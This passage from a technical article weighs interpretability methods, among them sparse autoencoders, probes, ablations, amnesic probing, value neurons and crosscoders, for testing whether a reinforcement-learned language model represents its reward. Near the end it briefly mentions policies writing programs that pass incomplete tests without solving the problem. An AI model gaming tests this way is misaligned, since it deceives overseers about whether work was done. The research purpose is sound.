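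This is a problem for a reward like VADER's, which adds up word ratings. An SAE on a random network could well have one feature for "great" and another for "awful". A judge would correctly call both relevant to the task, and a linear probe on the same activations would rely on both. The check would then find agreement in a network that had learned nothing. Running the entire check on a randomised copy of the policy would show how much agreement individual words can produce. The starting model is a stricter comparison, because it also contains whatever the network learned about sentiment in pre-training.

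In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also close for predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and for targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). However, the cosine restriction leaves room for learning, since a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a learned feature. The results therefore give more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt SAEs.

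Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE might still recover a reward estimate that is active on most texts, but it would probably miss a feature for a rarely used phrase that the reward model penalises.

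### Features that miss matching text

A feature can also be inactive on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma-2-2B, they found 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

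The new passages do not seem to be the problem. Annotators compared passages with examples that had activated the feature, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

Sensitivity is lower in larger dictionaries. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One cause is absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the pressure to use few features can leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra. In the film-review policy, a feature for praise could be inactive on "masterpiece" because a more specific feature covers that word. Ablating the praise feature would then not stop the policy from writing "masterpiece", and the researcher would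 underestimate how much praise contributes to the reward.

Only about 6% of the well-described features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so most lists of reward-relevant features would contain few features this insensitive. But Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a long context to activate, which removed about four fifths of their sample. The excluded features may well be less sensitive.

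### Feature rankings and interventions

Researchers often rank features by their correlation with reward or by a probe's weights, then ablate the top ones. Guo and colleagues prove that such rankings generally cannot determine what the ablation will do. Let $F(h)$ be the network's output for activation $h$, and let $h_1$ be one of the observed activations. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define

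$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

The two functions agree on every observed activation, so every correlation and every probe is the same for both. But an edit that moves the activation by $\Delta$ changes $F_\zeta$ by an extra $\zeta \cdot \Delta$. If the edit moves outside the directions in which the data vary, this extra change can have any size and either sign. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and more prompts would have covered more directions. Researchers who have the network's weights can avoid the problem by computing gradients.

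A probe can also mispredict an ablation when the network is most sensitive to a feature on the texts where ablation changes that feature most. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on half the texts and 0 on the rest. Where it is active, the output changes by 1 for each unit of the feature, and elsewhere the output doesn't respond to it. Ablation changes the feature by −1 on average, and the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted effect of −0.5, but the actual average effect is −1.

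How well a feature can be described is also a poor guide to how much it influences the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE for interpretability and for steering. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation fell to about zero.

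### SAE features compared with ordinary probes

If SAE features matched a network's own concepts, a probe that used only a few of them should do well, especially with little or noisy data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the full activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

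SAE probes also brought no gain on average when Kantamneni and colleagues used as few as two training examples, unbalanced the classes, or flipped some of the labels at random. On eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations, they often did worse than logistic regression. One probe for the phrase "living room" included a feature for scientific equipment. Using only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, instead of the top eight, raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) likewise reports that classifiers for malicious prompts rely on shortcuts in their datasets even when they use SAE features. Expressing a reward probe in terms of SAE features will not remove its spurious correlates.

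*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five types of SAE on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Even though each feature was a direction, the form SAEs are designed to find, none of the five types recovered the features perfectly. The experiment also reproduced the weak probing results that SAEs get on real language models. The SAEs had 4,096 entries, so at least three quarters of the true features had no entry of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real dictionaries to be smaller than the number of features in a language model.

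*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, collects several replies. One study found that SAE classifiers beat probes on Gemma models, but those probes used only the last token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, SAE probes that combined several tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once ordinary probes could also combine tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this difference in token use may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in their data and methods.

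Another reply is that prediction is the wrong test. Someone who already knows what to predict should train a probe, and an SAE is more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. This is a good defence of using SAEs in the check, because they can suggest features independently of the probe even if they predict reward less well. But poorer prediction may mean that the SAE's dictionary is missing part of what the probe reads.

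### When the probe and the dictionary disagree

If a probe predicts reward well but no feature in the dictionary matches it, that is only mild evidence against the probe, because SAEs miss so much. As an invented example, suppose the search finds a match in 40% of networks that represent reward and, by accident, in 5% of those that don't. It fails in 60% of the first group and 95% of the second. A researcher who was 50% confident that the network represents reward should still be 39% confident after a failed search.

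A linear probe offers a direct way to test whether the dictionary is to blame. Apart from its constant, its prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot (h - \hat{h})$$

The probe's prediction can be split into a part from the SAE's reconstruction and a part from the reconstruction error. If the error part predicts reward well on its own, the SAE's dictionary is missing something the probe uses. If the prediction comes almost entirely from the reconstruction, the information is in the dictionary but probably spread over many features. Other tests can narrow down the cause.

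| At fault | Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Its training data contained too little relevant text | A match appears after training on the policy's own outputs |
| Dictionary | It split the quantity among several features | The features follow the reward together, but none does alone |
| Dictionary | The encoder fails to activate the right entry | Optimising the feature strengths for each text activates it |
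| Probe | It reads a correlate | Its prediction changes when the wording changes but the reward does not |
| Reward hypothesis | Reward training did not create the quantity | A probe on the starting model does equally well |

Sometimes the dictionary contains a reward-relevant feature that the probe does not use. The probe may have picked up an easier correlate, such as positive words, that predicted reward equally well in its training texts. Retraining it on texts where the feature and the correlate diverge should then give the feature more weight. The probe may also be reading the wrong token. A probe on the average activation over the whole answer could reveal this. If neither change helps, the feature itself may be the problem. It may have a relevant description but no effect on the reward, or its large ablation effect may come from the outliers that Delisle and Tan describe. Using a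 second seed and checking the feature's cosine with the large direction would help rule out outliers.

The probe and the feature can also disagree when both are sound. The feature may drive a rewarded habit, such as thanking the user, without estimating reward, in which case a reward probe could reasonably give it no weight. The researcher can test for this by giving the policy texts it didn't write and checking whether the feature's strength rises and falls with the reward those texts earn. If it does, and the probe still gives the feature no weight, the probe's accuracy comes from something other than that feature.

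When the probe cannot predict reward and no feature looks relevant, the policy may have learned to earn reward without estimating it, or the methods may have missed an estimate that is there. Linear probes and SAEs both look for directions, so both could miss a quantity that the network stores along a curve. They may also have been applied to the wrong layer, or the test texts may vary too little in reward. The best test is to apply both methods to a network that must contain the quantity, such as the value function from the same PPO training. If they find value in its earlier layers, their failure on the policy becomes much more informative. If they fail there too, the methods are at fault, and their failure on the policy provides little evidence about what it learned.

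### Several dictionaries and a third method

The most direct safeguard against an unlucky dictionary is to repeat the whole check with several seeds and report every result. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE on models with two to eight billion parameters, so five seeds for one layer would take about two and a half days. For models as small as those Marks and colleagues used, training takes much less time.

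Researchers can also restrict the comparison to features that recur across seeds. Some evidence suggests that such features have similar effects. Delisle and Tan selected features that switch a model between "is" and "are", and the matching features from other seeds had success rates within half a percentage point of the originals. However, the restriction favours common features, so the irrelevant features in the comparison group should also recur and be active about as often as the features being tested. A feature can also recur because all the seeds share unrepresentative training texts.

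Training SAEs with more seeds can't correct a fault that all SAEs share, so a third method should not use one. The simplest option is to take the difference in average activation between high-reward and low-reward completions. Directions computed from such differences can be effective. In a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a direction taken from the raw activations and 42.3 for one built from SAE features, though the two used different layers. But this method uses the same reward labels as the probe, so if the two agree with each other and not with the SAE, the shared labels may be the reason.

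Ablating individual neurons avoids the dictionary and measures an effect, but neurons often respond to several concepts at once. Gradients also avoid the dictionary, and they don't require the researcher to choose a unit. The researcher computes how the log-probability gap between a high-reward and a low-reward completion responds to small changes in the activation, then checks whether moving along the probe's pattern changes the gap more than moving the same distance along other directions in which the activations vary. If it does, and no SAE feature matches the probe, the dictionary is more likely to be at fault than the probe. If the gap barely changes, the probe may still detect reward, but the test gives no evidence that the policy uses that information at that layer.

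## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe and an SAE may give matching results for a quantity that the policy never uses, because both describe what the activations contain, and activations can contain a lot of information that no later layer uses. To test whether the policy uses what the probe reads, a researcher has to change that quantity inside the network while keeping the text the same, then check whether the output changes. Marks and colleagues intervened in this way by ablating SAE features, but this tests only the features chosen for ablation, so the directions the probe reads also need to be tested.

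### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Removing a quantity tests whether the behaviour needs it. If the film-review policy recommends the film in 90% of its reviews, but in only 50% once a researcher has removed the probe's direction from the activations, the policy was probably using something along that direction. Adding the quantity tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. If it is, pushing the activations along the direction should turn lukewarm reviews into recommendations.

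Both tests can mislead. A policy with two copies of its reward estimate may do just as well after losing one, even if it normally uses both. Close to the last layer, some direction will raise the probability of the word "recommend", and pushing along it will produce recommendations even if it has nothing to do with reward.

Showing that an intervention's effect is specific requires two comparisons. The intervention should leave unrelated abilities intact, such as spelling the director's name, and interventions of the same size elsewhere should not have the same effect. *Prune to Probe* (2026) applies a strict version of the second comparison. It rejects any case in which random interventions move the outcome substantially, even if the targeted one moves it much further, because the network may just be fragile at that point. The comparison also needs more than one random intervention, since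 any single one may have an unusual effect. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of attention heads in Pythia 1B moved a score from 4% to 36%, but eight other random sets gave an average of 8%.

The best intervention on a reward estimate would cause a specific mistake that researchers can predict. Suppose a policy uses its estimate to decide whether to abandon a solution and start again. If a researcher raises the estimate halfway through a failing solution, the policy should continue when it would otherwise have started again. General damage to the network is unlikely to cause only that error.

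### Amnesic probing

Several directions may carry the same quantity, so removing one is often not enough. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer, which should predict words less well if it had been using the property.

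Removing hundreds of directions can ruin an activation whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT got 94% of words right, partly because the word was visible in the input. The last column of the table, calculated from unrounded figures, shows the damage beyond what random removal caused.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property | Extra damage (points) |
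|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 5.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 44.2 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 27.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | −0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | −0.5 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's predictions worsened when the property was removed. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a network can carry information that a probe can read but the network's next step doesn't use.

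The result for grammatical relations shows how an intervention can mislead. Removing them lowered word accuracy by 87 points, the largest loss of all, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs them. But removing random directions lowered it by 82 points, because only 30 of the 768 dimensions were left. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's training, both removals left word accuracy at 4.67%. This is weak evidence that the network uses grammatical relations, and *Prune to Probe*'s rule would exclude it.

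A second control tests whether the intervention removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 93% for fine parts of speech and 97% for coarse ones, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information as well. These recovered accuracies are slightly inflated, because the extra input and retraining also improved an undamaged BERT by three or four points. With a policy, a researcher could remove the value estimate and then supply the value calculated from many sampled completions. Marks and colleagues used neither control in their ablations.

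Removing a property from a layer may have no effect even if the network uses that property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one, and the same could be true of a reward estimate. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer could still recover the property nonlinearly.

### Value neurons

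Xu and colleagues combined probing with ablation in policies that solve mathematics problems. Their main policies are Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units, which reads the activation at one layer and predicts value, the chance that the finished answer will be correct. Its training minimises the squared temporal-difference errors over each answer:

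$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta_t^2\Big]$$

This pulls each prediction towards the next, and the last prediction towards the actual result. Information about the outcome therefore spreads backwards through the answer, and the probe learns to predict its own later predictions. To test the probe, Xu and colleagues took its prediction at the end of the question, before the policy had written anything, and calculated how well that prediction separated the questions the policy went on to solve from those it got wrong.

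They then discarded the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest total weight, and left the other weights unchanged. The AUC stayed roughly constant even with 99% of the inputs removed. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, which in the 7B model are about 36 of a layer's 3,584 coordinates. A few neurons are therefore enough to make the prediction, but the others may also carry the information. Testing that would require training a new probe on the others alone. A few neurons would also be enough if the probe were reading something as simple as the length of the question.

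Question length did nearly as well as the value neurons, with an average AUC of 0.62 against 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length did better on both sets, with 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems) and 0.65 against 0.63 on ARC (multiple-choice science questions). Xu and colleagues also report the value neurons' AUC at the best of 15 pruning levels, which gives the neurons an advantage over length. With 100 test questions from MATH500, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could reverse most of the individual comparisons. The probe still did slightly better than length (0.69 against 0.66) when Xu and colleagues trained it on MATH500 and tested it on easier problems.

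The ablations had much larger effects. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and reran the 7B policy on MATH500. Without ablation, it solved 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

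The random ablations had almost no effect in any layer, so an unlucky draw is not a plausible explanation. The policy clearly needs these neurons to solve the problems, but it is harder to establish that it needs them because they carry value. A policy that could no longer estimate its chance of success might waste effort or give up too early, but it should still solve the easy problems, and 1.2% is close to complete failure.

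The ablation also reduced accuracy outside mathematics. With the value neurons in layer 2 set to zero, the policy lost 38 points on MATH500, 40 on a set of school mathematics problems and 16 on ARC. The loss on ARC may be smaller because multiple-choice questions probably take less writing, which leaves fewer chances for errors to add up, and because guessing earns some marks. It therefore doesn't show that these neurons matter mainly for mathematics. If the ablation gave each token a 0.3% chance of ruining the answer, 74% of 100-token answers would avoid such an error, but only 22% of 500-token solutions would. A useful control would ablate random neurons until MATH500 accuracy also fell to 37%, then measure ARC. If ARC accuracy again fell by about 16 points, the difference between the tasks would be weak evidence about the value neurons. It would also help to test the ablated policy on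 long tasks that need no judgement of success, such as copying out a page of text.

### Large activations

The neurons may matter only because they are among the few coordinates with enormous values. Delisle and Tan describe work in which removing single weights that help produce such values severely degraded the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Setting such a coordinate to zero is a drastic change even if the coordinate has little to do with reward.

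Even a neuron with moderately large activations causes this problem if its average is far from zero. Suppose a neuron is normally at 50 and rises to 51 when success is likely. Setting it to zero removes this one-unit signal but changes the activation by at least 50. Holding it at 50.5 would remove the same signal while changing the activation by only half a unit. If the policy still failed, there would be a much stronger case that losing the value signal caused the failure.

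Xu and colleagues ran four extra controls in layer 2, ablating the massive activations and three related kinds of outlier. The strongest, which targeted "rogue dimensions" that dominate similarity between activations, left accuracy at 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons in the same layer. Ablating the massive activations had no noticeable effect, but this control may have come too early in the network. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that massive activations tend to appear abruptly in one early layer and then stay nearly constant until close to the end. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) locates that layer at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which this policy was trained. If Xu and colleagues number the layers in the same way, they applied the control before the layer where massive activations appear. They ran no such control in layer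 5, where the worst collapse occurred.

Massive activations can't directly explain the damage in layers 2 and 3, because they appear only in later layers. They could still be involved if the neurons ablated in layers 2 and 3 help create them. The most useful control would ablate unselected neurons with the same average size and spread as the value neurons, in each of the four layers. Repeating it on a Llama model would help less than the figures above suggest, since Delisle and Tan also found a dominant direction in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly at the first token.

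### Which neurons count as value neurons

Xu and colleagues list large activations and stability across rollouts among the confounds they have not resolved. The stability question is whether a probe trained on a fresh sample of the policy's answers would select the same neurons. It might not, because the probe's first layer has about 3.7 million weights for the 7B policy, and MATH500 supplies 400 training questions with one answer each. Many different sets of weights could fit such data, and large weights are also an unreliable guide to what a probe reads. Xu and colleagues credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the interventions, but they do not give its findings in their acknowledgement.

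The overlap between datasets doesn't rule out the large-activation explanation. A neuron with a very large activation has one on every dataset, so that explanation also predicts a high overlap. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For one layer of the 14B policy, it was above 0.6 for the school mathematics problems and ARC, so roughly 38 of each list's 51 neurons were the same. Random lists would score 0.005. The reported settings list a single seed for training the probes, which may have raised the overlap further. Two probes that start from identical random weights would select identical neurons before any training, and some of that agreement could survive training. Probes with different seeds, trained on different samples of answers to the same questions, would show whether it does.

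Xu and colleagues also compared the value neurons found by probes trained on the starting model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two policies that different groups had made from it by reinforcement learning. At 1% of neurons, the starting model's list overlapped with the policies' lists at 0.28 and 0.29, and the two policies' lists overlapped with each other at 0.24. The policies therefore had slightly less in common with each other than with the starting model, though one would expect the opposite if reward training had created a shared set of value neurons. Xu and colleagues conclude that value-related representations were already present in the starting model.

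The probe is trained to predict success at the task, which is related to the training reward only because that reward also comes from checking answers. These results therefore can't show whether the probe reads an estimate of the reward or of the policy's own ability. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in general-purpose Llama, Phi and Gemma models, which makes ability the more natural interpretation.

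### Dopamine neurons

They also searched for neurons that track the temporal-difference error, and named them dopamine neurons after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They estimated the errors by sampling, kept those with a magnitude above 0.3, and trained a second probe to predict them from activations averaged over each paragraph. In the 7B policy, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 over all layers. It fell to 0.15 when they lowered the cutoff to 0.1, so the probe works mainly on larger errors.

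In the 14B policy, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the policy found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved these peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% hardly moved them. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that value neurons and neurons like the one in layer 5 are closely related. However, zeroing only 1% of the value neurons had severely impaired the 7B policy's performance on mathematics, so zeroing 20% would probably disturb most later neurons, whatever they respond to.

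The second probe is useful. When the policy wrote four versions of each paragraph and the probe chose among them, average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% when the model estimated its own chance of being right. But the search program used the probe's score, so the gain shows that the activations contain good information about each step without showing that the policy acts on it. Xu and colleagues leave the test of sufficiency to future work. That test would steer these neurons and measure the effect on the policy's answers.

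### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether similar neurons in the striatum represent action-values. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the chance of reward for each changes from one block of trials to the next. Researchers estimate the animal's action-values from its choices with a simple learning rule:

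$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the chosen action, $R$ is 1 if the animal received a reward and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to only 0.55. The researchers then test whether a neuron's activity correlates with one of the two values but not the other.

This test misclassified 42% of the randomly drifting neurons in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulations as encoding an action-value, and it identified the same percentage of the simulated neurons that did encode one. The two researchers then paired real recordings from unrelated experiments with simulated action-values. The test classified 36% of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons, although these animals could not have been tracking the values of a simulated task.

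The mistake comes from counting trials as if they were independent. If two unrelated series each resemble their own previous value with correlations $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, a standard approximation for the number of independent observations in $n$ trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - \rho_x\rho_y}{1 + \rho_x\rho_y}$$

With 174 trials, the average session in their simulations, and both correlations at 0.95, this gives the equivalent of about nine independent trials. A correlation of 0.4 would be very strong evidence from 174 independent trials, but it is unremarkable from nine. Longer experiments don't necessarily help. For neurons that drift at random, the share of false discoveries grows with the number of trials, because the threshold for significance falls while the drift continues.

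Their remedy is to compare a neuron's activity with the action-values from its own session and with those from sessions on other days. The activity of a real action-value neuron should match the action-values from its own session best. In earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this test reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

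Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied that this remedy can be too strict. In their own experiments, the better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks were of similar length. Action-values on different days therefore rose and fell together, or in exact opposition, so even a real action-value neuron would correlate with action-values from other sessions. They added three other tests, including two that scramble a neuron's activity while preserving how slowly it changes. All four tests gave about 5% false positives on simulated neurons. In recordings from eight areas of the rat brain, the three added tests found significant action-value signals in every area but one. The comparison between sessions found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

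The two groups also disagree about neurons that encode only the probability of a choice. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that the standard analysis classified 38% of such neurons as action-value neurons. Choice probability depends on the difference between the two values, so these neurons correlate with both, in opposite directions. Random noise often hides one of the correlations, and the analysis then treats the hidden one as absent. Their solution uses the sum of the values:

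$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\ Q_1-Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Q_1) - \mathrm{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the two values vary equally, a neuron that follows only their difference is uncorrelated with their sum. Shin and colleagues found many neurons that followed the sum, the difference or both, and concluded that most areas mix these signals instead of encoding each in separate neurons. This finding counters the claim that the neurons encode only choice, but it also weakens the idea of distinct action-value neurons.

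Other experiments avoid slow drift or intervene directly. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports that value estimates in the monkey caudate, part of the striatum, flipped when a rare event occurred in the task. Gradual drift would not easily produce such a sudden change. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* concludes that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice is sufficient to create action-value representations in some striatal neurons. Identifying those striatal neurons still requires a statistical test that allows for drift, but value neurons in language models have not yet had a comparable test of sufficiency.

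### Slow changes within an answer

A probe that predicts value at every token faces the same risk. The value of a solution usually changes little from one token to the next, and the same is true of many activations, such as those that reflect the topic or how far the solution has progressed. If the correlation between neighboring tokens is 0.99 for both the value and the activation, the formula gives about five independent observations for a 500-token solution. A million tokens from 2,000 solutions therefore provide far fewer than a million independent observations. The risk is greatest for plots of single neurons, because the 14B policy has about 250,000 coordinates across its layers, and some of them will peak and dip in the right places by chance.

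Xu and colleagues' main test of the value neurons avoids this problem because it uses one prediction per question. It compares different questions, which is why question length matters so much. Xu and colleagues also partly answer the objection about choice probability. The policy's probability for its most likely first token predicted success with an average AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, so the value neurons must be tracking something else. Accidental matches are a greater risk for the dopamine neurons, although prediction errors are changes in value and should drift less than value itself.

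The comparison between sessions carries over easily to text. A researcher can check whether a neuron's activity on a solution fits that solution's value estimates clearly better than it fits those from other solutions of similar length. Shin and colleagues' warning applies here too. If value rises steadily in nearly every correct solution, the mismatched estimates will fit almost as well as the matching ones, and the test will miss real value neurons. Solutions in which value falls sharply and then recovers, because the policy makes a mistake and corrects it, would give a fairer test.

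## Changing the reward to see what the probe follows

A researcher can keep the texts fixed and change the reward used in training. The texts' sentiment, length and wording then stay the same, so if the probe's readings change with the reward, the probe is detecting something that training put into the network. If the readings don't change, the probe may need only what any language model computes from the text.

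### Designs and predictions

The design that takes the least work fits the same kind of probe to the starting model and to the policy, using the same texts. An AUC of 0.95 on the policy is weak evidence of a learned reward if the AUC on the starting model is already 0.94. A rise from 0.70 to 0.95 is stronger evidence, but the reward may not have caused it. Training a network to write film reviews could sharpen its sentiment features regardless of which reviews were rewarded. Marks and colleagues counted 13 film-opinion features out of 50 before training and 21 after, but they could not rule out this explanation for the increase.

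To tell whether the probe reads the learned reward or sentiment, the researcher can train a second copy of the starting model on a different reward, such as one for advising people not to see the film. The researcher should then apply the first copy's probe, unchanged, to the second copy's activations, because a new probe could do well just by reversing the first probe's weights, as with the swapped labels in the toxicity task. If the first probe reads the learned reward, it should now give its highest readings to reviews that warn people off, but if it reads sentiment, its readings should stay the same.

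If the probe's readings reversed, that would be strong evidence that it follows the reward. Unchanged readings would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the second copy may store its estimate of the reward along a different direction. The second copy may also use the same representation as the first for whether a review recommends the film, but apply it with the opposite sign in a later layer.

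An unrelated reward, such as one for naming the director, avoids this problem and lets the researcher fit new probes. Let $a_{ij}$ be the AUC of a probe that predicts reward $j$ from the copy trained on reward $i$. The quantity to calculate is

$$g = (a_{11} - a_{21}) + (a_{22} - a_{12})$$

Suppose probes predict the recommendation reward with an AUC of 0.95 on the first copy and 0.90 on the second, and the director reward with an AUC of 0.80 on the first and 0.88 on the second. Then $g$ is 0.13. If the probes read only what every copy computes from the text, $g$ should be about zero. A positive $g$ doesn't prove that the network estimates its reward, since a policy that names directors needs good features for directors.

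Random rewards control for the effects of training itself. If the reward is unrelated to the answer, the advantages average zero for every answer, and the expected update is zero apart from the effects of clipping. Even so, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, cite work in which spurious rewards improved accuracy by drawing out what a model had learned in pre-training. A feature that grows under both the real and the random reward therefore depends little on what the reward measures.

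The remaining design uses texts on which the proxy and gold rewards disagree, such as programs that pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem. A probe that gives these programs high readings may be following the proxy reward or just recognising the code that exploits the tests. To tell which, the researcher can repair the tests, train another copy of the model with them, and show it the same programs, which now receive no reward.

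| Comparison on fixed texts | Probe reads a learned reward | Probe reads a correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and policy | Clearly better on the policy | About as good on both |
| Copy trained on another reward | Readings follow that copy's reward | Readings stay the same |
| Copy trained on random reward | No better than on the starting model | As good as on the policy |
| Proxy and gold reward disagree | Follows the reward used in training | Follows wording, format or correctness |

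### Crosscoders

These designs test only the quantities that a researcher thought to probe for. Model diffing, the comparison of two networks' internal features, can turn up differences that nobody was looking for. Separately trained SAEs are awkward for this, because they number their features arbitrarily and often learn different ones. A crosscoder instead trains one dictionary on both networks. It reads both activations for the same text, computes one list of strengths $z$, and rebuilds each activation with a separate set of directions:

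$$\hat{h}^{\text{start}} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{start}} + b^{\text{start}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{policy}} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{\text{policy}} + b^{\text{policy}}$$

If training created feature $j$, the starting model does not use it, and the length of $d_j^{\text{start}}$ should shrink to almost zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the starting model's direction and the policy's direction. A common measure is the length of the policy's direction divided by the sum of the two lengths, which is 1 for a feature found only in the policy and 0.5 for one that both networks use equally.

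Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this measure can make old features look new. The original crosscoder penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths. Suppose both networks contain a feature with strength 1 and length 1. A single shared entry has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate entries, one for each network, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared entry. If the crosscoder learns two entries, one of them looks like a product of training. The penalty can also shrink a feature's direction in the starting model to zero when the feature is only weaker there.

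To detect these mistakes, they calculated how much to scale a supposedly new feature's direction to best rebuild each model's activations. If the scale is almost as large for the starting model as for the trained one, the feature isn't new. They tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder had assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, and most of them failed the test. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch mostly avoided the problem, because two entries for the same feature use up two of the limited places.

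They then added the contributions of supposedly new features to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. With the better crosscoder, the half of the features ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole answers, however, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the gap as its features did, so a learned reward could be in that error.

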